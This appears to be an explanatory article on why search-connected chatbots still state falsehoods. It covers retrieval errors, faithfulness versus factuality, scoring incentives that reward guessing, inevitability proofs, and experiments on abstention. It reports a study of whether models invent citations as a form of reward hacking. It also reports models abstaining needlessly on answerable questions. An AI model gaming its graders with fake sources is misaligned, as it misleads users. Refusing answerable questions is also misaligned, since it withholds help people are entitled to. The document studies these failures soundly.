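# Why language models with web search still state falsehoods, and whether "hallucination" is the right word for it

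## How a chatbot answers with web search, and where an answer can go wrong

A large language model is a program that generates text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on search-connected models, which can query a search engine and use the results while they answer. Search supplies information newer than the model's training, along with links that a reader can check. Search-connected models still produce false statements, meaning assertions that do not match the facts, whatever the cause. Sometimes this happens even though the correct source was among the search results, or the answer links to a real page that does not contain the claim. Most research on the problem uses the term "hallucination".

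### Prediction, training and context

Models work with tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one, usually one of the likelier ones, adds it to the text and runs the model again. After "The last ferry leaves at", most of the probability goes to clock times, because they follow such words in ordinary writing. This happens whether or not the training data included that ferry's timetable.

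The probabilities depend on the model's weights, a very large set of numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next token in an enormous collection of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the actual next token more probable. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) credits this stage with giving models their grammar, knowledge of the world and ability to reason. A model's parametric knowledge is what it can state from its weights, without looking anything up. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026), a survey of systems that combine models with search, describes this knowledge as frozen at training time and unreliable on niche subjects.

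A model fresh from pretraining continues text, so it may follow a question with more questions. Post-training teaches it to answer. Huang and colleagues describe two main steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rank alternative responses, a second model learns to predict their rankings, and developers adjust the first model's weights to favour responses that the second scores highly. Developers can also train a model to call outside tools, such as search engines. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) attributes recent gains in capability increasingly to post-training and to extra computation when the model is used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more training data.

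During an ordinary conversation, the model's weights stay the same and only the context changes from one question to the next. The context is all the text the model receives as input when it writes, including the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and any pages a search has returned.

### One question, from search to citation

Retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, means placing retrieved documents in the model's input so that it can answer from them. In the basic version, a program searches once, using the user's question, and passes the best-matching passages to the model. Mishra and colleagues contrast this with newer systems in which the model determines when to search, what to search for and whether the results are good enough. The chatbots' documentation describes the newer kind of system.

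In this invented example, a user asks a chatbot in December what time the last ferry leaves Port Arden for Skell Island on a Sunday. Under the ferry company's winter timetable, in force since 1 November, the last boat leaves at 17:40 on Sundays and at 18:20 from Monday to Saturday. In summer, the last Sunday boat left at 19:15.

The model first either calls the search tool or starts answering. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Web search tool*, Claude searches when a request depends on current or changing information, such as news or prices, and answers directly when stable knowledge is enough, such as established facts or the fundamentals of science. OpenAI's main interface for developers also leaves the choice to the model. A question about a ferry time should trigger a search. If it doesn't, the model answers from parametric knowledge and may write "18:30", an ordinary time for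 a last ferry. The sentence will read the same as if the model had found the time on the ferry company's website.

If the model does search, it writes a query that rarely matches the user's question word for word. OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT* gives the example of a researcher who asks for the latest on cancer drugs that target a protein called CCR8. ChatGPT might search for "CCR8 immunotherapy drug development 2025" and then send a narrower query based on the results. It can also use the user's approximate location and saved memories from earlier chats to rewrite the question. A rewrite can lose part of the question. If the ferry question were shortened to "Skell Island ferry Sunday", the top result might be for another company's boat from another harbour, with a last sailing at 16:50. The model could report that page accurately but still be wrong about Port Arden.

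The search engine then returns its results. In the basic version of Anthropic's tool, every result goes into the context as input, alongside the user's own words. In newer versions, the model can write and run a small program that filters the results first. This saves space, but a bad filter can remove the line that contains the answer. OpenAI's tool lets its reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before answering, open a page and look for particular text in it. An old or unreliable page can get in at this stage. A travel blog from July gives the last Sunday ferry as 19:15, which was correct then. If the model uses the blog instead of the company's site, its answer will be five months out of date. On its help page, OpenAI warns users that results and citations can be incomplete, outdated or incorrect, and tells them to open the source.

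The model can also open the right page and still give the wrong answer. The timetable has one column for Sundays and another for the rest of the week, and the columns may run together when software converts the page to plain text. The model then answers 18:20, which is on the page but under the wrong day. Long inputs make such errors more likely. Mishra and colleagues point to the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models ignore relevant material in the middle of a long context. Parametric knowledge can also cause errors. *Uncertainty Quantification for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the term "context inconsistency" for cases where a model relies on what it learned in training and disregards or contradicts the supplied text. A model whose training data held many copies of the summer timetable might write 19:15 even though its context contains "17:40". A disagreement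 between parametric knowledge and a document, or between two documents, is called a knowledge conflict.

The model writes the answer by the same process of prediction that produces all its other text. Without search, it computes

P(next token | question, answer so far)

and with search it computes

P(next token | question, retrieved pages, answer so far).

The vertical bar means "given". The weights determine P and are the same in both lines; only the material to the right of the bar has changed. Having the timetable in the context should make "17:40" far more probable. But prediction alone does not limit the model to what is in the timetable. After a correct "17:40" it may continue: "Foot passengers should check in 20 minutes before departure." The timetable has no check-in rule, but ferry companies' websites often do, so the sentence is a likely continuation.

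The citations come last. For Gemini, Google returns each citation as a web address with the start and end positions of the part of the answer it belongs to. Anthropic adds up to 150 characters of text from the cited page, which can be too short to cover the whole claim. The sample response in Anthropic's guide gives the mathematician Claude Shannon's date of birth and his birthplace, Petoskey, Michigan, and cites Wikipedia. The excerpt includes the date but ends before any birthplace, so a reader has to open the article to check Petoskey. In the ferry case, the model might give the correct time but attach a working link to the company's fares page, which lists prices but no sailings.

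The model can repeat the whole cycle. According to Anthropic, a single fact typically takes one to three searches and a comparison ten or more. Each round adds the search results to the context, often along with the model's conclusions from them, so an early mistake becomes part of the input for every later step. If the model has noted "last Sunday boat 19:15" after reading the blog, its next query may include that time and bring up the same blog again. Something similar happens in longer conversations. In *HalluHard*, a test built from multi-turn conversations, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) saw incorrect references from a model's first reply reappear in later ones.

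### Names for the errors

A factual error is a statement that conflicts with the world, while a faithfulness error is one that the supplied source does not support, even if it is true. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) takes this distinction from *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), a study of automatic summaries. One example in the 2020 paper is a summary of a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. The model gave the year of the election as 2016, which was correct but not in the article. But when trained annotators compared one-sentence summaries of 500 articles with the originals, more than 90% of the details added from outside the article were wrong. Those systems were far weaker than current ones, so the figure is a poor guide to today's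 chatbots, but the distinction still holds.

The ferry question can produce every combination of true or false with faithful or unfaithful:

| Sentence in the answer | Page in the model's context | True? | Faithful to the page? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The last Sunday ferry leaves at 17:40. | Winter timetable: Sundays 17:40 | Yes | Yes |
| The last Sunday ferry leaves at 19:15. | July blog: Sundays 19:15 | No | Yes |
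| The crossing takes 35 minutes. | Winter timetable, with no crossing time (it is in fact 35 minutes) | Yes | No |
| The last Sunday ferry leaves at 18:20. | Winter timetable: Sundays 17:40, other days 18:20 | No | No |

Fan and colleagues distinguish two kinds of citation failure. A reference failure occurs when a cited source does not exist or the answer misidentifies it, as when the model credits the ferry time to a "Skell Island Passenger Guide" that nobody published. A content-grounding failure occurs when the cited source exists but does not support what the answer attributes to it. In their example, a model correctly cited the paper on SimpleQA, a widely used set of short factual test questions, but described the questions as covering "time-sensitive knowledge", although the paper requires answers that do not change over time. A quick search will expose an invented title, but someone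 has to read the paper to find the mistake about SimpleQA. On research questions with search switched on, content-grounding failures were at least four times as frequent as reference failures in both of the models for which Fan and colleagues report the two separately.

The invented check-in rule is a content-grounding failure if the answer cites the timetable for it. Giving the correct time of 17:40 with a link to the fares page is also a content-grounding failure, even though the time matches the timetable in the model's context. A checker who compares the answer with the facts, or with everything the model retrieved, would miss this error, but one who opens the link would find it.

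A model can also abstain, meaning that it declines to answer or says it does not know. "I could not find a current Sunday timetable" is a good reply if the search found only the July blog, but a poor one if the winter timetable is in the context. In a separate test with short questions, Fan and colleagues found that models abstained more readily on made-up artworks and papers than on real but obscure ones. This is a problem for users, who have more reason to ask about the real ones.

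Researchers disagree about which of these errors count as hallucinations. Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur (2026), in *Hallucinations in LLMs*, define hallucination to include any factually incorrect content, so the 19:15 copied from the July blog would count. Fan and colleagues treat retrieval errors separately, so under their definition a faithful copy of an outdated page would not count. They also exclude reasoning errors, whereas Huang and colleagues classify a mistake in solving an equation as a faithfulness hallucination. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) says the many overlapping schemes suggest that the field is still working out its categories.

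People commonly call all these failures "hallucination", a word that some researchers defend and others want to replace. It covers both misreading a fact and trusting misinformation, which *HalluWorld* (2026) treats as different problems with different remedies. Mathematical proofs, controlled experiments and product audits also count different errors, so a result from one kind of study does not necessarily apply to another.

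## Mathematical theory: why training on text produces confident guesses

On 11 November 2025, researchers asked three chatbots what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT gave "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth" as one of the most common meanings. Claude named an investment fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong. The chatbots either did not search the web or could not, and none of them replied "I don't know" or asked for more context.

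*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026), by Kalai, Nachum and two colleagues from OpenAI and the Georgia Institute of Technology, uses the example to introduce a two-part theory. First, pretraining leads a model to make up facts that it cannot work out from patterns in its training text. Second, later training could teach the model to abstain instead, but most of the tests that developers use to compare models give more credit for guessing. The paper defines hallucinations as plausible falsehoods stated with confidence, although its theorems cover errors of any kind. The argument first appeared in a preprint, *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Two of the four researchers had already proved an earlier form of the central result in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024).

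### From writing text to sorting it

A language model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes a false statement, and neither does one that only recites documents from an error-free training set. A proof that models err therefore can't apply to all of them. Kalai and colleagues prove their result for models that reproduce the statistics of their training text well, which is the aim of pretraining. They assume that this text contains no errors, to show that a model will produce errors even then.

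The method turns a language model into a classifier that labels texts as valid or erroneous. All the plausible texts on a subject are divided into a set V of valid texts and a set E of erroneous ones. Half of the test examples are valid texts, drawn as often as they occur in the training distribution, and half are erroneous texts, drawn from E with equal probability. The classifier labels an example valid if the language model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of erroneous texts, and labels it an error otherwise. The classifier needs no extra training, because it uses the same probabilities that the model uses to write.

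Theorem 1 connects the two tasks:

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The error rate is the probability that a text written by the model is erroneous. The misclassification rate is the share of test examples that the classifier labels wrongly. |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of erroneous ones, and it is usually small because erroneous texts far outnumber valid ones. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the texts above the threshold and their total probability in the training distribution.

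For example, a question about someone's birthday has one correct date and, ignoring leap years, 364 wrong ones. "I don't know" also counts as valid, so the ratio of valid to wrong answers is 2/364, or about 0.5%. If the classifier mislabels 10% of the examples and δ is zero, the model's error rate is at least 20% minus 0.5%, or 19.5%.

The factor of two comes from the design of the test. Half of the test consists of errors, all weighted equally, so each erroneous text has a weight of 1/(2|E|). The classifier accepts a text as valid only if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, so any error it accepts has a probability more than twice its weight in the test. Valid texts that the classifier rejects lead to errors less directly. A calibrated model gives the texts below the threshold the same total probability as the training distribution does. Each valid text among them can account for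 at most 1/|E|, so the rest of that probability must go to errors.

A weather forecaster is usually called calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days given a 30% chance of rain, and likewise for every other percentage. The theorem requires much less, because δ concerns only one threshold. Pretraining also tends to bring δ close to zero. If the model gave the texts above the threshold too little total probability, scaling up all their probabilities by the same factor would improve its predictions, so training would move the weights in that direction. OpenAI's measurements on multiple-choice questions, reprinted in the 2025 preprint, show that GPT-4 was well calibrated after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

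A program that composed entire documents at once would face the same statistical bound as a model that writes one word at a time, because any set of probabilities for whole documents can be rewritten as a series of next-word probabilities. Word-by-word writing is a common explanation for made-up facts, since a model can start a sentence that has no true ending. Kalai and Vempala accept that this may matter in practice, because a real model can do only so much computation per word.

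### Facts that appear only once

The theorem predicts few errors where valid and erroneous texts are easy to tell apart, as with spelling, and many where no pattern separates them. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, compares this to sorting photographs of pets. With enough labelled examples, a program can learn to tell cats from dogs, but no number of examples will teach it to work out a pet's birthday from a photograph.

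Kalai and Vempala illustrate the problem with a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich for lunch last Tuesday at a named restaurant. A good predictor of text should treat such sentences as fairly likely, because people often write them. But if a program makes up the name, day and place, the sentence will almost certainly be false. The better a program imitates what people write, the more often it will produce such sentences.

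How often a pretrained model answers incorrectly depends on the singleton rate. A singleton is a question that the training data answers exactly once, and the singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training data appear only once, the model will answer at least about 20% of birthday questions incorrectly.

A model could memorise every birthday that appeared once, so these errors need not concern those people. Singletons matter because they indicate how much the training data left out, an idea that goes back to an estimator devised by Alan Turing. If a fifth of the butterflies in a collector's net belong to species caught just once, roughly a fifth of future catches will be of species the collector has not yet seen. Similarly, a singleton rate of 20% means that about a fifth of future birthday questions that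 call for a date will concern people whose birthdays the model never saw. A calibrated model abstains about as often as abstentions appear in its training text, and text about birthdays mostly gives dates. So the model gives a date for these people too, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right.

The full statement has some correction terms. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

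where N is the number of training examples and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. The third term allows for chance in which facts the training data happens to include. It matters a good deal in small datasets. With a million examples it is about 12 percentage points, which reduces a floor of 20% to less than 8%. With ten billion it is under 0.2 points, and the floor is about 19.3% if the model is perfectly calibrated.

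The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* contains the proof. The training data carries no information about a birthday that it omits, so one can imagine drawing that date at random after training. Whatever labels the classifier has given to the possible dates, it will then be wrong half the time on average. The supplement also describes a calibrated model whose error rate is close to the theorem's lower bound. It memorises every answer in its training data and picks at random when it answers any other question. With a singleton rate of 20%, it errs on 20% × 364/365, or 19.9%, of questions, apart from a small sampling term. The lower bound for all calibrated models therefore could not be much higher.

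Kalai and Vempala proved a similar bound in 2024 for models that write without being asked anything and never abstain. As *Innovation* (2026) summarises that result, a calibrated model hallucinates at a rate roughly equal to the share of facts missing from its training data. The 2026 version adds questions and abstention. It also assumes that each fact can be written in only one way and that no answer gives a clue to another, whereas the 2024 proof allows for different wordings and some connections between facts. Both proofs assume an idealised world with no errors in the training data. Kalai and colleagues say that a study of actual models by Miao and Kearns largely corroborates the link between errors, singletons and calibration.

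The singleton result accounts for some errors much better than others. It fits how rarely models get a country's capital wrong, since capitals appear often in the training data. But books and articles also tend to appear many times, on authors' web pages, in catalogues and in other works' references, so their singleton rate should be low. Yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and Vempala found no statistical reason for this and suggested that a model may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else.

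The 2026 paper attributes such cases to a poor model, meaning one that cannot represent something in its training data. For example, an old kind of language model predicted each word from only the previous two. After "was completely out of", it makes the same prediction whether the sentence began with "She" or "He", so it must get "her mind" or "his mind" wrong at least half the time. In the preprint, DeepSeek-V3, which receives words as tokens rather than letters, answered "2" or "3" in ten trials when asked how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK. DeepSeek-R1, which spells the word out before answering, counted correctly. The preprint adds other causes, including falsehoods in the training data, questions unlike any in that data, and problems that would take too much computation.

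### Why later training leaves guessing in place

These theorems do not rule out teaching a model to abstain during post-training. Vempala (2025), in a talk also called *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, saw no reason in principle why post-training could not reduce the error rate to zero. Later experiments show that models have internal signals of when they are likely to be wrong. The second half of the theory is about why developers have not made fuller use of these signals.

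Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for anything else, including "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has an expected score of 1/365, while one that abstains scores zero, so guessing is the better strategy however small the chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues checked ten influential benchmarks, mostly from leaderboards as of June 2025, and found that nine gave no credit for expressing uncertainty. The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' questions on a ten-point scale. Even there, "I don't know" could be graded as unhelpful and score below a helpful reply that contains factual errors.

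Results on SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, show how this affects rankings. In the researchers' run, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. The newer GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it got only 20.8% wrong because it abstained on 63.2%. A leaderboard that counts only correct answers ranks o4-mini first. When the researchers told both models that only correct answers would earn credit, GPT-5-mini almost stopped abstaining. It moved slightly ahead, with 21.8% correct against o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%.

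Post-training can also teach a model to guess, even if its developer never looks at a leaderboard. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), the people who rate answers during post-training often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and the model trained to predict their ratings learns the same preference. Language models used as graders tend to favour longer answers, even when these contain mistakes.

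### Scoring rules that make abstention pay

An old remedy from school exams is to deduct marks for wrong answers. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and an error costs L points. If the chance of being right is p, a guess has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × L

which is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). The table applies this rule to a model with a 60% chance of being right.

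| Penalty for an error (L) | Guess only if the chance of being right exceeds | Expected score of a 60% guess | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.6 | Guess |
| 1 | 50% | 0.2 | Guess |
| 3 | 75% | −0.6 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | −3.0 | Abstain |

Researchers had penalised errors before, but usually without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question. A single hidden penalty cannot suit every question, because a wrong answer about the load limit of a lift can do far more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. With a stated rule, a model can guess when the penalty for a mistake is low and decline to answer when it is high. Kalai and colleagues want established benchmarks to adopt such rules, because separate tests for hallucination rarely make it onto the main leaderboards.

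In February 2026 they tested which kind of scoring would encourage a developer to adopt a simple safeguard, using all 4,326 SimpleQA questions and four leading models of the time. With the safeguard, a model answers each question twice, independently, and judges whether its answers agree. If they do, it gives the first answer, and if not, it abstains. The next table shows the results when the prompt did not mention scoring. The error rates follow from the published scores, since with a penalty of 1 a model's score is its share of correct answers minus its share of wrong ones.

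| Model | Correct, without check | Correct, with check | Wrong, without check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the errors in three of the models and a third in the fourth. It also discarded some correct answers, so all four models scored lower on ordinary accuracy, with Gemini falling from 0.71 to 0.61. A developer competing on accuracy would have a reason to leave the check out.

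When the prompt stated a penalty of 1, the check raised every model's score, including Gemini's from 0.46 to 0.55. Stating the penalty also raised the scores of models that did not use the check, GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22. When there was no penalty and the prompt said so, scores were again slightly higher with the check, and Gemini scored 0.73 with it and 0.71 without. In that test, however, the researchers had the model pick the better of its two answers instead of abstaining, so the small gain does not show that abstention can improve accuracy.

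Deducting a point for each error favoured the check even when the prompt did not mention the penalty. Under that rule, the check raised Gemini's score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating the penalty also lets a model abstain more when errors lose more points. These models did so, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the check, which is worse than if they had never answered.

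### Does scoring cause the guessing?

The SimpleQA experiment shows that accuracy scores can penalize a useful safeguard. It involved no training, so it cannot show that such scores made the models guess. OpenAI says that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but encourage developers to build models that guess. This pressure seems to have limits, since OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained often and scored lower than o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy.

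*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) comes closer to a test. It examines whether models learn to invent references because answers with references look better to whoever scores them. The study compared twelve versions of openly available models, taken before post-training and after each of its stages, on 900 questions about US case law, science and medicine. A third of the questions called for well-known works, a third for obscure but real ones, and a third had no real work to cite.

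On the obscure works, the estimated share of answers with at least one fabricated or misused citation rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after it. Asking for at least two citations raised the share across all the questions from 34.2% to 73.7% in post-trained models, but lowered it from 9.0% to 0.8% in models that had only been pretrained.

This is roughly what one would expect if post-training rewarded answers for looking well sourced. But Naboulsi had also preregistered the more specific prediction that the increase would be steepest for obscure works, and the increase was about as steep for well-known ones. Pretrained models also seldom cite anything. One included a citation in only 5.3% of its answers, against 76% for its final version, so part of the contrast comes from models that ignored the request for references. The post-trained models may have written two references simply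 because the prompt asked for two. Naboulsi concludes that the incentive explanation is possible but unproven, and that testing it would require an experiment that changes the reward during training.

In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield accepts the mathematics but thinks the remedy would harm the user experience, because people want confident answers to any question and a chatbot that abstained more often would not provide them. Xing adds that estimating confidence takes more computation than guessing, and would still do so if computing became cheaper. Xing's business argument is not backed by a trial of how users respond, but it identifies a real gap in the proposal, because new leaderboards would change what developers compete on without changing what customers prefer. Kalai and colleagues also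 concede that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that does well under stated rules may behave differently in ordinary use.

### Whether such errors are inevitable

The claim that language models will always make things up often rests on a different proof. In *Hallucination is Inevitable*, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) consider an imaginary world where every question has exactly one correct answer, given by a function that a computer could calculate. They define a model as hallucinating if, however much it is trained, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

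The proof uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor used to compare the sizes of infinite sets. It starts with a list of all the models under consideration, at every stage of their training, and a list of all the questions. It defines the correct answer to the first question as something other than the first model's answer, the correct answer to the second question as something other than the second model's, and so on, so every model is wrong at least once. In a stronger version, the correct answer to each question differs from the answers of all the models up to that point in the list, so every model is wrong about infinitely many questions. The argument works for any model that a computer can run, whatever its design or training data.

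The correct answers in this world are chosen only to contradict the models. The proof doesn't show that birthdays or ferry times behave this way, and it gives no error rate. Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* that errors can be unavoidable and still rare. Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice. Suppose that users ask the first question on an endless list half the time, the second a quarter of the time, the third an eighth, and so on. A model that gets only the first twenty questions right will err less than once in a million uses.

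Some later papers draw more from the proof than it supports. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) concludes that, if the proof is correct, developers should aim to manage and disclose errors instead of eliminating them. But the proof gives no error rate, so it cannot show how many errors there will be to manage. *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle* (2025) cites the proof to support the view that the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, makes errors inevitable. The proof applies to every computable model, so it gives no reason to single out transformers. It does identify some tasks that no model with limited computing time can do, such as listing every string of a given length when the list grows exponentially.

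Kalai and colleagues reply that such errors are inevitable only for models that have only been pretrained. They describe a system that answers what it can from a database of questions and answers and a calculator, and otherwise replies "I don't know". It never makes a false statement, and their theorem doesn't apply to it because it is badly calibrated as a predictor of text. Kalai and Vempala, despite their paper's title, had also warned against concluding that hallucination is inevitable.

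The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers will never hallucinate, although their formal definition would count "I don't know" as a mismatch with the correct answer. Their claim is about models that must eventually answer questions outside their training data. Kalai and colleagues allow a model to decline such questions, but their preprint cites other researchers' proofs that, for many kinds of language, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. A developer can avoid false statements by accepting a model that says less. How much less depends on how well the model can identify its wrong answers, which the inevitability proofs do not cover.

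### What search changes

The singleton result depends on the model having no way to find out the answer, and a search can provide one. If the ferry company's winter timetable is in the model's context, the model can read the time of the last Sunday departure there, even if it missed that fact in training. Xu and colleagues say that their theorem about all computable models does not apply once a model can draw on outside knowledge. Looking things up can also help with facts that the training data did contain. Kalai and Vempala saw good reason to let a model consult a database while it writes, even one built only from its training data, because the model may lack the capacity to store every book and article title.

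Theorem 1 has a version for models that respond to prompts, and a prompt can include a retrieved page. The inequality still holds for pretrained models, but its lower bound on the error rate may be close to zero. If the prompt contains the timetable, a good classifier can easily accept "17:40" and reject "18:20", and a low misclassification rate makes the lower bound low. In 2024, Kalai and Vempala saw no clear statistical reason for a model to contradict a document it has been given. In principle, a program could compare each draft with the document and filter out the mistakes.

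The theory still applies when a search fails. The 2025 preprint points out that right-or-wrong scoring rewards guessing in any model, including one with a search engine. If the model finds only a blog from July, or nothing, it might earn the point by guessing a plausible time, but it can't earn it by answering "I could not find a current timetable". OpenAI adds that searching will never bring accuracy to 100%, because some questions have no answer that anyone can find.

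The theory also helps explain the details that a model adds to what a page says. The invented check-in rule in the ferry example is a guess about an arbitrary fact, like a guess at a birthday. Finding the right page for one part of an answer does not supply the facts for the rest. A grader who rewards complete, confident answers may prefer the version with the invented rule.

When the correct answer is on the page and the model still gets it wrong, the error needs another explanation. A model that reads 18:20 from the weekday column has failed to represent the table properly. This fits the category of a poor model, but the category doesn't explain what went wrong. A model that repeats 19:15 from the old blog has copied a false statement, as a pretrained model can copy falsehoods from its training data. And if the model has read "17:40" but writes the summer time from what it learned in training,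 neither missing facts nor a reward for guessing explains why the text it read had so little effect.

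## Experiments that hand the model the documents

When a search-connected chatbot gives the wrong ferry time, a user often cannot tell whether the search missed the right page or the model misread it. Researchers can separate these errors by leaving out the search. They choose the documents themselves, put them in the model's context and ask questions whose answers they know. If the correct timetable is in the context and the answer is still wrong, the model made the error while reading the documents or writing the answer. Researchers can then change one thing at a time, such as removing the line with the answer, altering it or surrounding it with other pages.

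### Related pages that lack the answer

Searches often return pages that are on the right subject but don't answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) calls a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible, definite answer. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes it sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so the July blog with the old summer timetable would count as sufficient context for the ferry question.

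The researchers used Gemini 1.5 Pro to sort three collections of questions and documents by this definition, after checking that it agreed with human labels in 93% of 115 difficult cases. In one collection, whose questions require several facts, the documents were insufficient for 55.4% of the questions. When documents were insufficient, the models often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Adding documents also lowered the models' overall abstention rates: Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%, Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6% and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Joren and colleagues suggest that any material in the context may make a model more confident.

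The fall in abstention alone does not show that the documents did harm. All the questions had answers, so a model should abstain less once it has useful pages, and the documents did raise accuracy. Even with insufficient context, the models answered 35–62% of questions correctly. They had learned some of the answers in training, and some questions were yes-or-no, so a guess would be right half the time. Testing whether documents make a model less likely to abstain when it lacks the answer requires questions that it cannot answer from either the documents or its training.

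For *DeclineCraft*, Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro (2026) wrote 300 such questions about Minecraft, a video game whose developers keep adding items. The models could consult the game's wiki only as it stood on 31 March 2025, and the questions were about things the wiki documented later. One question was how many armour points copper horse armour provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armour. Gemma 4 31B replied that the context did not contain the answer. Qwen3 32B said that there was no such item, so it would provide 0 points. Llama 3.3 70B, which had no documents in that run, said 8. *DeclineCraft* counts only Gemma's reply as a correct abstention, because an item's absence from old pages does not show that it doesn't exist today.

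Another 700 questions, answerable from the old wiki, test whether a model abstains too readily. The table gives averages over 27 models in 40 configurations, because the researchers ran some models both with and without step-by-step reasoning.

| Documents supplied | Admitted not knowing, on unanswerable questions | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 24.3% |
| Five passages, retrieved once | 56.4% | 68.5% |
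| The same, with up to two more rounds of retrieval | 46.4% | 69.3% |

The first five passages made most models more likely to attempt the answerable questions and to decline the unanswerable ones. This qualifies the earlier finding that documents reduce abstention, since that study had no unanswerable questions. Later rounds of retrieval undid part of the benefit and added almost no accuracy. In one case, GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after further retrieval returned a passage about Magma Cubes, it answered from that passage.

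Chatbots that search repeatedly are closer to the setup in the third row than to the one in the second. But a chatbot on the web may eventually find the right page, which was impossible in this experiment regardless of the number of rounds. The design also does not show whether the drop came from the extra text, the follow-up queries or the prompt, which included an instruction to judge whether the context was sufficient.

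Newer and larger models were no better at admitting ignorance than older and smaller ones, although the larger models answered more questions correctly. After the additional rounds, GPT-5 mini's rate fell from 70.3% to 52.7%, while Gemini 3 Flash's fell only from 71.3% to 66.7%. Training a model to abstain can also make it decline answerable questions. Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained this way, admitted ignorance on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for the model it was built from, but it attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones. Larger models can be overcautious too. In *LIT-RAGBench* (2026), a test in Japanese and English, Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest rate of needless abstention, at 25.9%.

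Many questions have several parts, and a page may cover only some of them. Mohammadi (2026) built 30 small cases of this kind for *When the Knowledge Runs Out*. In one, a user asks whether visa applicants must pay the UK's health surcharge, whether healthcare is then free and whether their family is covered. The supplied text covers the first and last points but not what the payment buys, so it does not support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is free for the whole family.

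When the prompt did not explain how to use the material, Claude Haiku 4.5 made unsupported claims about 71% of the missing parts, and the older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B about 90%. Mohammadi then added one sentence telling the models to answer only from the material and to point out anything it did not cover. The rates fell to zero for Claude and 6% for Llama. The models could evidently leave the gaps unfilled, and had filled them because nothing told them not to. The invented check-in rule in the ferry example is an error of this type.

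Some errors survived the instruction. The material said that most programmes require an English score of 6.5, but a model answered that the score needed was 6.5. Such small exaggerations are hard to count. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged its own answers under the stricter instruction, it found an added claim in 2% of the parts that the material covered, while the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one in 17% for the same answers. This was a small pilot, and Mohammadi alone wrote the cases and checked the judges by hand.

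Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, gave small models passages in which a plausible falsehood replaced the correct answer. Explicitly telling the models to abstain worked well when the evidence was missing, but not when it was misleading.

### When the page and the model's knowledge disagree

In a typical knowledge-conflict experiment, researchers ask the model a question without documents and record its answer. They then supply a page that gives a different answer and ask again.

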